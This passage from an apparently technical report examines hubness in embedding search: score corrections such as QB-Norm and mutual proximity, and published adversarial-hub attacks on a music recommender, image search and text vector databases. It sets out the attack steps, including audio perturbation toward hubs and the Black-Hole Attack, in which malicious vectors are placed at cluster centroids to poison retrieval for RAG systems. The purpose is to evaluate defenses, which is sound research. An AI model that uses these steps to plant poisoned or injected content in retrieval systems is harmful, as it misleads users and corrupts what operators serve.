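Pan and colleagues also measured how unevenly the results fell across the gallery, using the skewness of the k-occurrence counts. For plain CLIP on Flickr30k with the test queries, skewness was 2.24 without a correction, 0.50 with the inverted softmax and 0.07 with Sinkhorn normalization. Lower skewness doesn't always bring better retrieval. In Wang and colleagues' test of CLIP4Clip on MSR-VTT, the ordinary inverted softmax had a skewness of 0.18 and an R@1 of 44.2 percent, while the dual version had a skewness of 0.57 and an R@1 of 45.0 percent.

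### When the query bank is a poor match

Bogolin and colleagues tested the bank of movie descriptions as part of an experiment in which they varied the bank and kept the model and gallery fixed. They used TT-CE+ on MSR-VTT, where R@1 is 14.9 percent without a correction, and gave each bank 5,000 captions.

| Source of the bank | Globally corrected retrieval | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
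|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT training captions | 15.8% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Captions of similar videos | 15.2% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Descriptions of movie scenes | 14.8% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Deliberately narrow selection from MSR-VTT | 14.5% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The last row uses the training captions that together retrieved the fewest different videos. Although these captions came from the right collection, they hurt retrieval nearly as much as the movie descriptions did. Evidently, a bank has to cover the whole gallery as well as resemble what users type. In the parts it doesn't cover, an item's penalty reflects its similarity to a few unrelated captions rather than how often it comes up in users' searches.

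The dynamic version is safer because a narrow bank also produces a small activation set, so the correction stays off for most queries. Its score in the last two rows, 14.9 percent, equals the uncorrected score because the correction changed almost nothing. When Bogolin and colleagues enlarged the activation set by including the top ten results for each movie description instead of only the first, R@1 fell to 14.5 percent.

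This safeguard weakens when the bank is broad. According to Pan and colleagues, the activation set can then contain more than 99 percent of the gallery, so the correction stays on for nearly every query. With fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO and a bank of validation captions, a smaller set than the training captions, every correction they tried lowered R@1. It fell from 47.5 percent to 47.2 with the dynamic inverted softmax, 46.9 with the ordinary one, 45.9 with dual-bank Sinkhorn and 44.8 with single-bank Sinkhorn. The dynamic rule protects retrieval when the bank misses most of the gallery, but not when the bank covers the gallery and gives a wrong estimate of which items are popular.

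A poor bank hurts Sinkhorn normalization more than the other corrections. Pan and colleagues tested different bank sizes on Flickr30k and found that the inverted softmax beat the dual-bank Sinkhorn version when the bank was smaller than the set of test queries.

Nearest neighbor normalization was less affected by small or borrowed banks. For CLIP on Flickr30k, R@1 was 64.8 percent with a tenth of the training captions and 64.9 percent with all of them. With MS COCO captions as the bank, the gain on Flickr30k was 4.9 points instead of 5.8. The gain shrank more in the other direction, with Flickr30k captions adding only 3.0 points on MS COCO instead of 7.1. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each pairing, which must have limited these losses, and an operator without labeled test searches couldn't do the same.

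A borrowed bank can help on quite different material. Chowdhury and colleagues used MS COCO captions to correct searches for photographs of people in 23 occupations. The share of first results that showed the right occupation rose from 56.5 to 69.6 percent, and men were less overrepresented among the top results.

### Computation and storage

Nearly all the computation happens before the first search. Once the operator has compared every gallery item with every query in the bank, the inverted softmax needs only one stored sum per item. For a million items with 512-number embeddings, the embeddings take about 2 gigabytes and the stored sums about 4 megabytes. CSLS needs equally little storage.

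The dynamic version also stores a mark for each item in the activation set, and each search first has to find the ordinary top result to determine whether to apply the correction. Globally corrected retrieval needs much more storage. For each item, it looks up where the user's query ranks among the bank queries, so it has to keep all N × M similarities. These would take up about 240 gigabytes for a million items and 60,000 bank queries.

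Chowdhury and colleagues timed the preparation step. With CLIP on MS COCO, comparing every image with the whole bank took 22.7 seconds on a GPU. Using an index to look up only the nearest bank queries took 0.41 seconds and lowered R@1 by 0.1 points. Across eight encoders, the index was 55 to 161 times as fast, and the loss never exceeded 0.2 points. The test gallery has only 5,000 images, but if the time grows in proportion to gallery size, a million images would take about 75 minutes by full comparison and under a minute and a half with the index.

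Sinkhorn normalization also produces one number per item, but each of its ten rounds processes the entire table of bank queries and gallery items. The operator must hold that table in memory or recompute it each round. Pan and colleagues report no running times. The weights also depend on the whole gallery, so each upload slightly changes the correct penalty for every other item.

Exact mutual proximity scales worst, since doubling the gallery quadruples the work. A gallery of a million items has about 500 billion pairs, roughly eight times as many comparisons as matching the same gallery against a bank of 60,000 queries. At 100 million items the ratio is over 800. The normal-curve version avoids this growth. Roman Feldbauer and Arthur Flexer compared the older families of corrections in 2019. According to Bogolin and colleagues' summary of that study, the methods were effective, but the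 quadratic growth in computation made them unsuitable for large data sets without shortcuts.

Another approach is to reduce hubness while training the encoder. *NeighborRetr* (2025) describes a training objective that lowers an item's similarity by its centrality, a measure of how close it is to other items in general. On MSR-VTT, adding this objective raised the summed recall score by 2.0 percent and cut the number of hubs by 25 percent and antihubs by 29 percent. Searches then need no query bank or stored penalties, but the operator must be able to train the encoder, which rules out models available only as an online service. An image uploaded after training also gets no penalty of its own, however many queries it matches.

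## Mutual proximity in a music recommender

The only published test of mutual proximity against deliberately crafted hubs appears to be on a music recommender, the kind of system the method was developed for. The recommender belongs to FM4 Soundpark, a website run by the Austrian radio station FM4, where musicians upload their songs and anyone can listen for free. FM4 (2013) counted more than 6,000 bands on the site since its start in October 2001, and its staff regularly pick songs from it for airplay. An attacker can add an item to the gallery by registering as a musician.

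### How the recommender compares songs

Soundpark originally showed its newest uploads first, so older songs soon became hard to find. To make them easier to find, a research team in Vienna built a recommender that lists the five songs most similar to any track a visitor selects. *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation* (Flexer and Stevens, 2017) describes how it works.

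The recommender, which uses no neural network, takes two minutes from the middle of a song, cuts them into overlapping frames of 46 milliseconds and describes each frame with 20 numbers. These mel-frequency cepstral coefficients capture the broad shape of the sound's spectrum, which listeners hear as timbre. The system then ignores the order of the frames and fits a single Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution, here in 20 dimensions) to all of them. It keeps only the Gaussian's mean μ, which holds the 20 averages, and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the 20 numbers vary together.

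To compare two songs, the system uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution describes data drawn from another. The result depends on which song comes first, so the system uses a symmetrized version. Adding the two directions gives, for Gaussians in 20 dimensions,

D(x, y) = ½ tr(Σₓ⁻¹Σᵧ + Σᵧ⁻¹Σₓ) + ½ (μₓ − μᵧ)ᵀ(Σₓ⁻¹ + Σᵧ⁻¹)(μₓ − μᵧ) − 20

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term equals 20 when the two covariance matrices match and is larger otherwise. The second term grows with the difference between the songs' average timbres, relative to how much the timbre varies within each song. Two identical songs therefore have a distance of zero.

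This distance produces many natural hubs. Flexer and Stevens examined 7,665 songs and counted a song as a hub if it appeared in more than 25 other songs' lists, five times the average. They found 291 hubs, the largest of which appeared in 419 lists, while 2,661 songs appeared in none. They also simulated 100,000 listening sessions in which visitors clicked on recommendations at random. The visitors spent 57 percent of the time on hubs, which made up 3.8 percent of the catalogue.

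Mutual proximity cut the number of hubs to two and the largest k-occurrence to 30. The share of songs that appeared in at least one recommendation list rose from 65 to 92 percent. A cruder method, which keeps a recommendation only if each song is in the other's top five, removed every hub but left 60 percent of the songs unreachable. It also left many songs with no recommendations, so the average simulated session ended after 2.4 songs instead of the intended 20. Mutual proximity avoids this because it reorders the candidates and still gives every song five recommendations.

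### Moving a song toward a hub

Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, attacked the uncorrected recommender on a catalogue of 15,750 Soundpark songs. Their attacker knows exactly how the recommender works and has the whole catalogue. The attacker finds the existing hub nearest to their own song and alters the recording until the two songs have similar Gaussians, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker steers an image toward the average of many queries.

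If x is the original waveform, δ the change added to it and t the chosen hub, the attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + α · D(x + δ, t)

The first term keeps the change quiet, the second pulls the song toward the hub, and α sets the balance between them. The attack takes up to 500 small steps, each in the direction that lowers this sum, and no point of the waveform may move by more than a fixed limit ε. Every ten steps, the attack checks how many lists the altered song would appear in and stops once the number exceeds a chosen threshold. In preliminary tests, using a random hub or the largest hub as the target did not significantly improve the results.

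| Threshold for k-occurrence | Songs above it before the attack | Songs the attack pushed above it | Average k-occurrence of those songs | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.1% | 40.5% | 48.5 | 39.1 dB |
| 75 | 0.5% | 19.6% | 119.6 | 38.8 dB |
| 125 | 0.1% | 14.2% | 183.0 | 38.5 dB |

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the music with that of the added change. At 39 decibels, the music has about 8,000 times as much power. Based on their listening examples, Prinz and colleagues describe changes at about this level as often imperceptible, or audible as high-frequency noise in quiet passages. After the attack, more than 90 percent of all songs appeared in more lists than before, including most of the songs it failed to turn into hubs.

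These hubs appear in far fewer results than the adversarial images do. A song with a k-occurrence of 183 is in 1.2 percent of the catalogue's lists, whereas Zhang and colleagues' image came first for 85 percent of captions. Part of the difference arises because the attack stops as soon as the song passes the threshold. The attacker also has no modality gap to exploit, because the recommender compares songs with songs.

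### The defended recommender

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer defended against this attack with mutual proximity in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They used 5,000 Soundpark songs and kept the threshold of 25.

On clean data, the correction reduced the number of hubs from 202 to 3 and the share of songs that the system never recommends from 33.3 to 8.2 percent, so visitors can reach another quarter of the catalogue through recommendations. Retrieval accuracy rose from 43.7 to 47.7 percent, so there was no visible loss of quality. However, Hoedt and colleagues measured accuracy only by whether neighboring songs share a genre label, which is a coarse standard because the musicians choose the labels themselves from a list of six.

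Without the defense, the attack turned 44.1 percent of the songs into hubs. Hoedt and colleagues then adapted the attack in three ways. One version still moves the song toward a hub in the original distance, but raises the limit on the change tenfold. The other two are designed to bring the song closer under mutual proximity.

Minimizing mutual proximity is awkward for the attack because the measure counts songs. The attack uses the slope of the quantity it is minimizing to choose small changes to the waveform that would improve its result. A tiny change in a recording usually doesn't affect any ranking, so the count stays the same and its slope is zero. When two songs do swap places, the count jumps, which doesn't give a usable slope either.

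The two attacks therefore use a differentiable approximation, a smooth function that stays close to the count and has a useful slope. In a single comparison, mutual proximity gives a score of 1 if song j is farther from x than y is, and 0 otherwise. An S-shaped curve can replace this step, with a value near 0 if j is much closer than y, near 1 if j is much farther away, and ½ if the distances are equal. The sum of these curves over all songs changes slightly with every small change in the recording. The normal-curve version of mutual proximity is also smooth.

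| Attack | What it minimizes | Limit on the change (ε) | Songs turned into hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no defense | Size of the change and distance to a hub | 0.1 | 44.1% |
| Adapted, original distance | Size of the change and distance to a hub | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Adapted, mutual proximity | Size of the change and approximate mutual proximity distance | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| Adapted, mutual proximity, size ignored | Approximate mutual proximity distance only | 1.0 | 5.7% |

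The songs that still became hubs were also noticeably noisier on average than those that had become hubs in the undefended system. If the waveforms run from −1 to 1, as digital audio usually does, a limit of 1.0 hardly restricts the attack, and nothing else limits the noise in the last version.

The attack's 0.4 percent success rate is weak evidence that the defense works. An attack aimed directly at mutual proximity should do at least as well as one that ignores it, yet this one did about six times worse, and it also took steps half as large. The more likely explanation is that the search got stuck, because removing the requirement that the change be quiet raised the success rate about fourteenfold, to 5.7 percent. A better approximation or a longer search might raise it further, so 5.7 percent is best treated as a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

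The 5.7 percent is also a rate per song, and an attacker can upload more than one. If each song had an independent 5.7 percent chance of becoming a hub, 20 songs would have a 69 percent chance of producing at least one. An attacker could improve the odds by testing many recordings privately and uploading only those that work. Noise would deter a band that wants to win listeners, but not a spammer who only wants plays.

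Hoedt and colleagues also applied mutual proximity after the attack, to the 2,206 songs that had become hubs in the undefended system. Of these, 2,193 (99.4 percent) stopped being hubs. An operator who discovers an attack late could therefore undo nearly all of it without identifying the altered songs. But this attacker had not anticipated mutual proximity. Only 13 songs, or 0.3 percent of the catalogue, remained hubs, whereas the best attack adapted to mutual proximity made hubs of about 285.

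### Why a song can't be everyone's mutual neighbor

The way mutual proximity combines neighbor ranks explains most of this success. Let r be the rank of song y among song x's neighbors, and s the rank of x among y's neighbors. In a catalogue of n songs, the product form of mutual proximity is about (1 − r/n)(1 − s/n). When r and s are small compared with n, this is close to 1 − (r + s)/n, so the recommender in effect sorts songs by r + s.

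An attacker can make r = 1 for any number of songs, but s must be different for each one. For example, the 500th song in the attacker's own list has s = 500.

Let r be a recording's rank in a song's neighbor list, and s the song's rank in the recording's list. Suppose, as a constructed example, that an altered recording is the nearest neighbor of 500 songs in a catalogue of 5,000, and that the fifth-best unaltered recording for each of these songs has r + s = 30. The altered recording makes the top five only where 1 + s is below 30, which is true for at most 28 songs. It drops out of at least 472 lists, however well the attacker has tuned the sound. This fits Flexer and Stevens' result that the largest hub in their corrected catalogue appeared in 30 lists.

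The ceiling varies between songs. An isolated song may have no close mutual neighbors, so its fifth-best candidate may have a sum of several hundred. The attacker's recording can then get into that song's list even with a large s. A recording that got into the lists of many such songs could rise well above 30, and an attacker with the full catalogue could search for them. None of the three adapted attacks deliberately did this.

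### How far the result carries over

Every song in the recommender is both a query and a gallery item, so the system has all possible queries in advance and can calculate s exactly, which most search engines cannot do. A search engine that accepts typed sentences has to estimate s from a query bank, so a hub aimed at a subject that the bank barely covers can exceed the ceiling.

Such a hub might do well even on Soundpark. Hoedt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered song appeared in more than 25 lists, or about 0.5 percent of the catalogue. A promoter might be content with 20 lists if they all belonged to songs by one popular band. Mutual proximity would have little effect on that recording, because its s would never need to exceed 20. Nobody tried such an attack on the recommender, and it would have counted as a failure in the published success rates.

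The original attack's choice of target also helps the defense. The attack moves songs toward existing hubs, but nearly all of those hubs lose their popularity under mutual proximity, so closely copying one gains little. Placing a recording at the center of a group of songs, as the image attack does with captions, might work better.

The features also limit how far the result applies. Timbre statistics come from a fixed formula, and Flexer and Stevens estimated that the songs vary in only about 14 independent dimensions. An attacker can often steer a trained encoder, the source of neural embeddings, with much smaller changes. The catalogue of 5,000 songs is also small enough to compute mutual proximity exactly, since it has only about 12.5 million pairs.

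No independent team has confirmed the results either. Arthur Flexer helped develop mutual proximity and build the recommender, and he co-authored the work on both the attack and the defense. Hoedt and colleagues published their code but could not release the songs, so another team would have to collect its own.

No published test of mutual proximity against adversarial hubs in neural embeddings had been found by December 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked neural text embeddings in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* but tested three other corrections as defenses. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) mentions mutual proximity only as a remedy for natural hubs and proposes detecting crafted ones instead.

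## Querybank normalization against adversarial images

Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalization (QB-Norm) against their own adversarial images. Their study is the main evidence on how well a standard correction works against crafted hubs in neural embeddings. QB-Norm stopped universal hubs from ever ranking first but barely weakened hubs aimed at a single concept.

### The setup

Zhang and colleagues repeated the universal and concept-specific attacks on ImageBind and MS COCO with querybank normalization in place. They built the hubs without accounting for the defense, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't try to work around it.

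They chose QB-Norm because they consider it the first correction practical for modern image search, and because later methods follow the same design with small changes to the querybank. They kept Bogolin and colleagues' default settings, which apply the correction only if the top result is in the activation set of suspected hubs.

The study doesn't give the size or source of the query bank, though its first version, from 2024, describes the bank and the test queries as captions of the same general kind. Its formula sums over only the K bank queries most similar to an item, whereas the original method sums over the whole bank, and the study doesn't give a value for K. K was probably large enough to cover most of the bank, because a variant that uses only the nearest queries gave much weaker protection.

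### Universal hubs lose first place

| | No hub, no correction | No hub, QB-Norm | Hub, no correction | Hub, QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant images, R@1 | 48.4% | 49.9% | 10.9% | 49.7% |
| Relevant images, R@5 | 72.7% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| Relevant images, R@10 | 81.0% | 82.3% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| Universal hub, R@1 | – | – | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Universal hub, R@5 | – | – | 98.1% | 11.5% |
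| Universal hub, R@10 | – | – | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Universal hub, median rank | – | – | 1 | 700 |

With QB-Norm, the hub never ranks first, and relevant images rank first almost as often as in a clean gallery, so the attack has little effect on anyone who looks only at the first result. QB-Norm also improves ordinary retrieval here, raising clean R@1 by 1.5 points.

The first version of the study also tests a second encoder, a partly trained AudioCLIP that is much worse at finding the right image. With this encoder, QB-Norm again cut the hub's R@1 to zero, from 65.5 percent, and raised clean R@1 from 18.8 to 26.6 percent.

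The protection is weaker below the top result. With ImageBind, the hub still reaches the top five for 11.5 percent of captions, or about 2,900 of them. One odd picture among the top five may not bother a person scrolling through photographs, but a system that passes those five results to a language model would include the attacker's image in about one search in nine. Any text or instructions in the image would then become part of the model's input.

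### Why the hub still reaches the top five

With QB-Norm, the hub's median rank is 700, yet it is in the top five for 11.5 percent of captions and in places six to ten for only another 0.7 percent. Its remaining high ranks cluster in the top five because QB-Norm's switch sometimes leaves the correction off. If the correction had always been on and had pushed the hub down by varying amounts, its positions should be more spread out.

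Without a correction, the hub ranks second to fifth for 13.0 percent of captions and second to tenth for 13.9 percent. In each of these searches, a genuine image ranks first. If that image is outside the activation set, QB-Norm returns the ordinary ranking and the hub keeps its rank. Suppose this happens in 88 percent of these searches, and that the hub never reaches the top ten when QB-Norm applies the correction. The hub would then be in the top five for 11.4 percent of captions and in the top ten for 12.2 percent, which is almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues measured.

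The same calculation closely matches the other published results. For the first version's ImageBind test, with a share of 90 percent, it predicts 9.7 percent for the top five and 10.4 percent for the top ten, and the measured values are 9.7 and 10.3 percent. For AudioCLIP, with a share of one third, it predicts 6.1 and 7.9 percent, and the measured values are 6.2 and 7.6 percent.

The hub itself is probably why the activation set contains so few genuine images, even though an item qualifies easily. Once the hub is in the gallery, it is also the top result for most bank queries, and each query adds only its top result to the set. With ImageBind, only about 15 percent of queries like those in the test add a genuine image. AudioCLIP's hub ranks first for fewer queries, so more genuine images enter the set and the correction is applied more often.

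This account also makes it very unlikely that the bank consisted of the test captions. If it had, the first result for every test caption would be in the activation set, so the correction would always be on.

An operator could probably remove most of these appearances by adding more than one result per bank query to the activation set, which would then also include the images ranked just behind the hub. Bogolin and colleagues found that with a well-matched bank this did not harm ordinary video search, where R@1 was 17.0 percent with one result per query and 17.1 with ten. However, it gives less protection against a poorly matched bank. Leaving the inverted softmax on for every search would have a similar effect, with even less protection if the bank is poor. Neither change has a published test against adversarial hubs.

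With QB-Norm, relevant images reach the top five slightly more often when the hub is present (74.1 percent) than when it is absent (73.8 percent). This is probably because the hub is in the activation set, so it turns on the correction in the 85 percent of searches where it would have come first, including some that would go uncorrected in a clean gallery.

### Hubs aimed at one concept

Zhang and colleagues treat universal hubs mainly as a benchmark, because users would soon complain about an image that appears in thousands of unrelated searches. QB-Norm did much worse against hubs aimed at one concept, which are harder to notice, than against universal hubs.

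| Hub | Queries | R@1, no correction | R@1, QB-Norm | R@10, no correction | R@10, QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Targeted | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Word-based | Unrelated | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Cluster-based | Targeted | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

Word-based hubs kept four fifths of their first places among the targeted captions, and cluster-based hubs kept nearly all of them.

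The rows for unrelated queries show that QB-Norm also helps the attacker by hiding the hub from searches it doesn't target. Without a correction, a cluster-based hub that targets about 25 captions comes first for roughly 2,100 unrelated ones. These stray first places are the hub's most visible weakness, and QB-Norm removes nearly all of them. The hub's median rank for unrelated captions drops from 24 to 4,016 in a gallery of about 5,000, while the attacker still wins the targeted searches.

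The first version of the study used five other concepts, chosen because the bank had no queries about them: Amazon, LeBron James, Spotify, the Olympics and Marilyn Monroe. Under QB-Norm, four of the five hubs ranked first for every query about their concept, and the Olympics hub ranked first for 93.4 percent of its queries. On average, the hubs reached the top ten for only 4.4 percent of the ordinary MS COCO captions.

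### Testing the mismatch explanation

According to Zhang and colleagues, concept-specific hubs evade the defense because the targeted queries differ greatly from the typical queries in the bank. This explanation fits the five named concepts well. For example, if the bank has no queries about Spotify, a hub's popularity among Spotify searches can't add to its penalty.

It fits the cluster-based hubs less well. Their targets are ordinary MS COCO captions, so a bank of similar captions should contain some on the same subjects. As in the earlier worked example, normalization could still fail to suppress such a hub, either because the hub is outside the activation set or because its penalty is too small.

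The results for unrelated captions help to tell these apart. A hub outside the activation set keeps every first place it had, including those for unrelated captions. But the cluster-based hubs' share of unrelated first places fell from 8.6 to 0.1 percent, so nearly all of those first places must have belonged to hubs in the set. A few hubs that often appeared for unrelated captions could dominate this average, so some that rarely did may have stayed outside. QB-Norm picked out most of the hubs that appeared for many unrelated captions, and the correction was on when users searched for those hubs' subjects, but it was too weak.

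The same penalty can be too weak for queries on the hub's subject and severe for all others, as in this constructed example. The bank has 1,000 queries, two of them on the hub's subject, and β = 20. The hub has a similarity of 0.60 to queries on its subject and 0.20 to all others. The true match has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and the background value of 0.014 to all other queries. Irrelevant images have the background value for every query.

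| Image | User's query | Similarity | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | On its subject | 0.60 | 0.642 | −0.042 |
| True match | On the hub's subject | 0.31 | 0.359 | −0.049 |
| Hub | Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.642 | −0.442 |
| Irrelevant image | Unrelated | 0.014 | 0.359 | −0.345 |

The hub still ranks just above the true match for queries on its own subject. For unrelated queries, it falls below irrelevant images, consistent with the median rank of 4,016. Adding a third query on the hub's subject to the bank would raise the hub's penalty to 0.660 and move it below the true match.

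This also explains why the universal hub ranks near 700 rather than near the bottom. The inverted softmax gives extra weight to an item's strongest similarities. An ordinary photograph is close to a few captions and far from the rest, so its penalty is high compared with its similarity to a typical query. A universal hub is about equally close to all captions, so for most searches the correction leaves it above most irrelevant photographs but well below the relevant ones.

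The mismatch thus often arises because a cluster makes up too small a share of the captions. It holds about 0.1 percent of them, while the earlier worked example required 0.25 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a real service might need millions or billions of bank queries to represent its users, but a larger bank with the same mix of subjects wouldn't raise that share.

Word-based hubs are harder to interpret. Common words probably appear in far more than 0.25 percent of the 25,000 captions, or about 63, yet these hubs lost only a fifth of their first-place rankings. This is possibly because a word-based hub ranks high for only some captions containing its word. It ranked first for 28.6 percent of them, and bank queries far from the hub add little to its penalty. A word in 150 captions might then count as if it appeared in about 43, too few to demote the hub. Results broken down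 by word frequency would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report only the average over 100 words.

### The cheaper variant, and what it implies for CSLS

Zhang and colleagues also tested the universal hubs against a faster correction that uses only each item's nearest bank queries. According to their reference list, this is Chowdhury and colleagues' nearest neighbor normalization.

| Correction | Universal hub, R@1 | Universal hub, R@10 |
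|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| QB-Norm | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Nearest neighbor normalization | 3.3% | 45.2% |

The faster method keeps the hub out of first place in most searches, but the hub still appears in the top ten in almost half of searches. This is a serious failure for a system that uses several results, and this kind of hub is the easiest to detect.

This is the closest available test of CSLS against adversarial images because the two corrections differ mainly in the strength of the penalty, α, which CSLS fixes at ½. Zhang and colleagues don't report their settings, so the result can't be converted directly into a figure for CSLS.

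They attribute the weaker protection to a difference between an item's nearest bank queries and the full range of queries that the hub targets. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because an average over the nearest queries measures how well an item fits its best captions rather than how many captions it fits. An ordinary photograph also fits a few captions well, so by this measure a universal hub looks only moderately more popular than a normal image.

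The next table gives a hypothetical example based on the average similarities measured in ImageBind. It assumes that ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.30 to their nearest bank queries, and that the hub has 0.50. It sets α to 0.75, a value that Chowdhury and colleagues used with the 16 nearest queries and a bank of MS COCO captions.

| Image | Similarity to the user's query | Score with α = 0.75 | Score with α = 0.5, as in CSLS |
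|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.161 |
| Universal hub | 0.392 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| Irrelevant image | 0.014 | −0.211 | −0.136 |

With α = 0.75, the hub scores below the true match but far above irrelevant images. It competes mainly with photographs that partly fit the query, which is consistent with a low R@1 and a high R@10. With the CSLS value of α, the true match leads the hub by only 0.019 instead of 0.069. Small variations between images and captions would often reverse a lead this narrow. If the tested α was near 0.75, standard CSLS would therefore probably let the hub rank first in more than 3.3 percent of searches.

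A higher α would help against the hub, but raising it past the value that suits the collection would worsen ordinary retrieval. Even at α = 1, the hub in this example would outscore an irrelevant image, with −0.108 against −0.286. The inverted softmax avoids this problem because it sums similarities over the whole bank, so an item close to a thousand queries gets a larger penalty than one equally close to ten.

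### How soon the correction covers a new upload

These results assume that the operator updates the defense as soon as the hub enters the gallery, which Zhang and colleagues call the diligent version. In the lazy version, the operator recomputes the penalties and the activation set periodically, for instance once a night. A hub uploaded between updates isn't in the activation set, so until the next update the correction stays off whenever the hub ranks first, and the system behaves as if it had no defense.

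It might even do slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues describe the new item's stored similarities as zero until the update. With 1,000 bank queries and β = 20, zeros give a penalty of 0.345. An image at the background similarity gets 0.359, and an image that resembles any bank query gets more. If a genuine image narrowly beats the hub and triggers the correction, the hub's smaller penalty could then move it ahead of the genuine image.

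If updates run nightly, an attacker who uploads just after one has almost a full day before the next. That may be enough for a spammer promoting a brief sale or a false story about breaking news. The attacker can also return the next day with a new hub made from a different picture.

The diligent version seems practical for a bank of moderate size, although Zhang and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive in real deployments. A new image doesn't change the inverted softmax penalties of the images already stored, so the operator only has to compare the new image with the bank. The activation set is also easy to maintain if the operator records the top result and score for each bank query. A new image joins the set if it beats any of those scores, and an image leaves the set when it no longer ranks first for any bank query.

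At the speed Chowdhury and colleagues measured for a full comparison, a site with a million uploads a day would need only about 75 minutes of GPU time a day. But a bank of a billion queries would be at least 1,600 times as large as the entire set of MS COCO captions, so each upload would take at least seven seconds, and the site would need more than 80 GPUs.

An operator can keep each uploaded image out of search results until its penalty has been computed, so that no image is searchable without one. With a moderately sized querybank, the uploader would hardly notice the delay.

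Prompt scoring doesn't help if the bank is out of date. When users start searching for a new product or a person who has just become famous, the bank has no queries on the subject, and a hub aimed at it is in the same position as the Spotify hub. Adding queries takes more computation than adding images because the operator has to compare each new query with the whole gallery. The new queries also have to make up a large enough share of the bank, and collecting that many will take time for a subject that has only just appeared.

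### Changing the images instead of the scores

Zhang and colleagues considered a different kind of defense, which targets the crafted pixels. It uses methods developed against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a neural network to make errors. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and feature squeezing reduces the number of distinct colors or smooths the image. The operator applies one of these to each upload before encoding it, hoping to destroy any small changes that turned the image into a hub.

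Unlike QB-Norm, this approach needs no query bank and doesn't depend on how popular the attacker's subject is, so in principle it could work against concept-specific hubs as well as universal ones. It also applies to each image at upload, which leaves no exposure window.

But the transformations also remove information that the encoder uses to recognize genuine images. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, they cut clean R@1 by an average of 14.1 percent, while QB-Norm raised it slightly. This loss occurs whether or not anyone is attacking. Hubs that the attacker had adapted to the transformations still ranked first for 24.6 percent of queries.

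An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can evade compression more easily. A hub usually has to keep looking like the attacker's advertisement or product, which limits how much its pixels can change. A hub meant only to spoil results can look like noise, so the attacker can make changes large enough to survive compression. QB-Norm doesn't have this weakness because its penalty depends on where the encoder places an image, not on how the image was made.

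For an ordinary image search, QB-Norm is the better choice against universal hubs. It fails against hubs aimed at one concept, which is a reason to add another defense, but transformations have a serious drawback because they lower the quality of every search.

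## Centering and related corrections in a text vector database

An attacker who starts from an image has to find pixels that the encoder will place near the queries. A database of text embeddings can be easier to attack, because some operators load ready-made vectors, which lets an attacker write the vector directly. Li and colleagues call this the Black-Hole Attack in a study posted in April 2026 and revised in October. Their study is also the main test of centering and two related corrections against crafted hubs. These corrections move the embeddings themselves instead of rescaling the scores.

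### An attacker who writes the vector

Each record in a text vector database pairs an embedding, which determines the ranking, with the passage that the search returns. Normally an encoder computes the embedding from the passage. An attacker who supplies both can attach a phishing link or a false claim to any embedding, including one that no real text would produce. The attacker faces no equivalent of the 16-color-step limit that kept Zhang and colleagues' images looking normal.

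The attacker still has to get the records into the database. Li and colleagues point to public platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share a dataset with its embeddings already computed. An attacker can download such a dataset, add malicious records and upload it again. An attacker who can export vectors from the target database can work from those instead, and exporting a tenth of them gives more than half the effect of a full export.

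The attack has three steps:

1. Sort the stored vectors into 100 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Calculate the average, or centroid, of each cluster.
3. Insert malicious vectors at each centroid, each shifted by a small random amount, with more of them in larger clusters.

In the April tests, each database held 100,000 passages from one of three question-answering collections: HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions (NQ). The poisoning rate was 1 percent, or 1,000 malicious vectors, so each cluster received about ten, just enough to fill a top-ten list. This may be why higher rates improved the attack very little. The attack used far more malicious vectors than Zhang and colleagues, who needed only a single image.

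With Contriever, a text encoder from Meta, malicious vectors filled 93.7 percent of all top-ten results on HotpotQA, 80.5 percent on MS MARCO and 83.2 percent on NQ. The share of queries with at least one malicious result was 94 percent or more. In a question-answering system called LongRAG, the attack cut the answer score on HotpotQA from 49.7 to 24.6. Malicious vectors all placed at the center of the whole collection filled only about 30 percent of the top-ten results.

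The revised study adds a variant for attackers who know the encoder but can't see the stored vectors. They encode questions from public datasets, cluster them, and put the malicious vectors at the cluster centers. The questions don't have to match what users will ask, because questions resemble one another in form and their embeddings gather in similar regions even when their subjects differ. Those regions are offset from the passage embeddings. This variant is the closest to the image attack, which also averaged a sample of queries.

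When an attacker writes a vector directly into the database, the vector doesn't match its own text. An operator who knows the encoder can check for this by re-encoding a random sample of an imported dataset and comparing the results with the stored vectors. If 1 percent of the records are malicious, a sample of 500 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Li and colleagues don't test this check.

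### Why a centroid beats the stored passages

The earlier example of random points with 100 coordinates shows why the attack works. Two typical points are about 14.1 units apart, but each is only 10 units from the center. A natural hub is only slightly closer to the center than other points are, but an attacker can place a vector at the center itself, where Li and colleagues found almost no genuine vectors.

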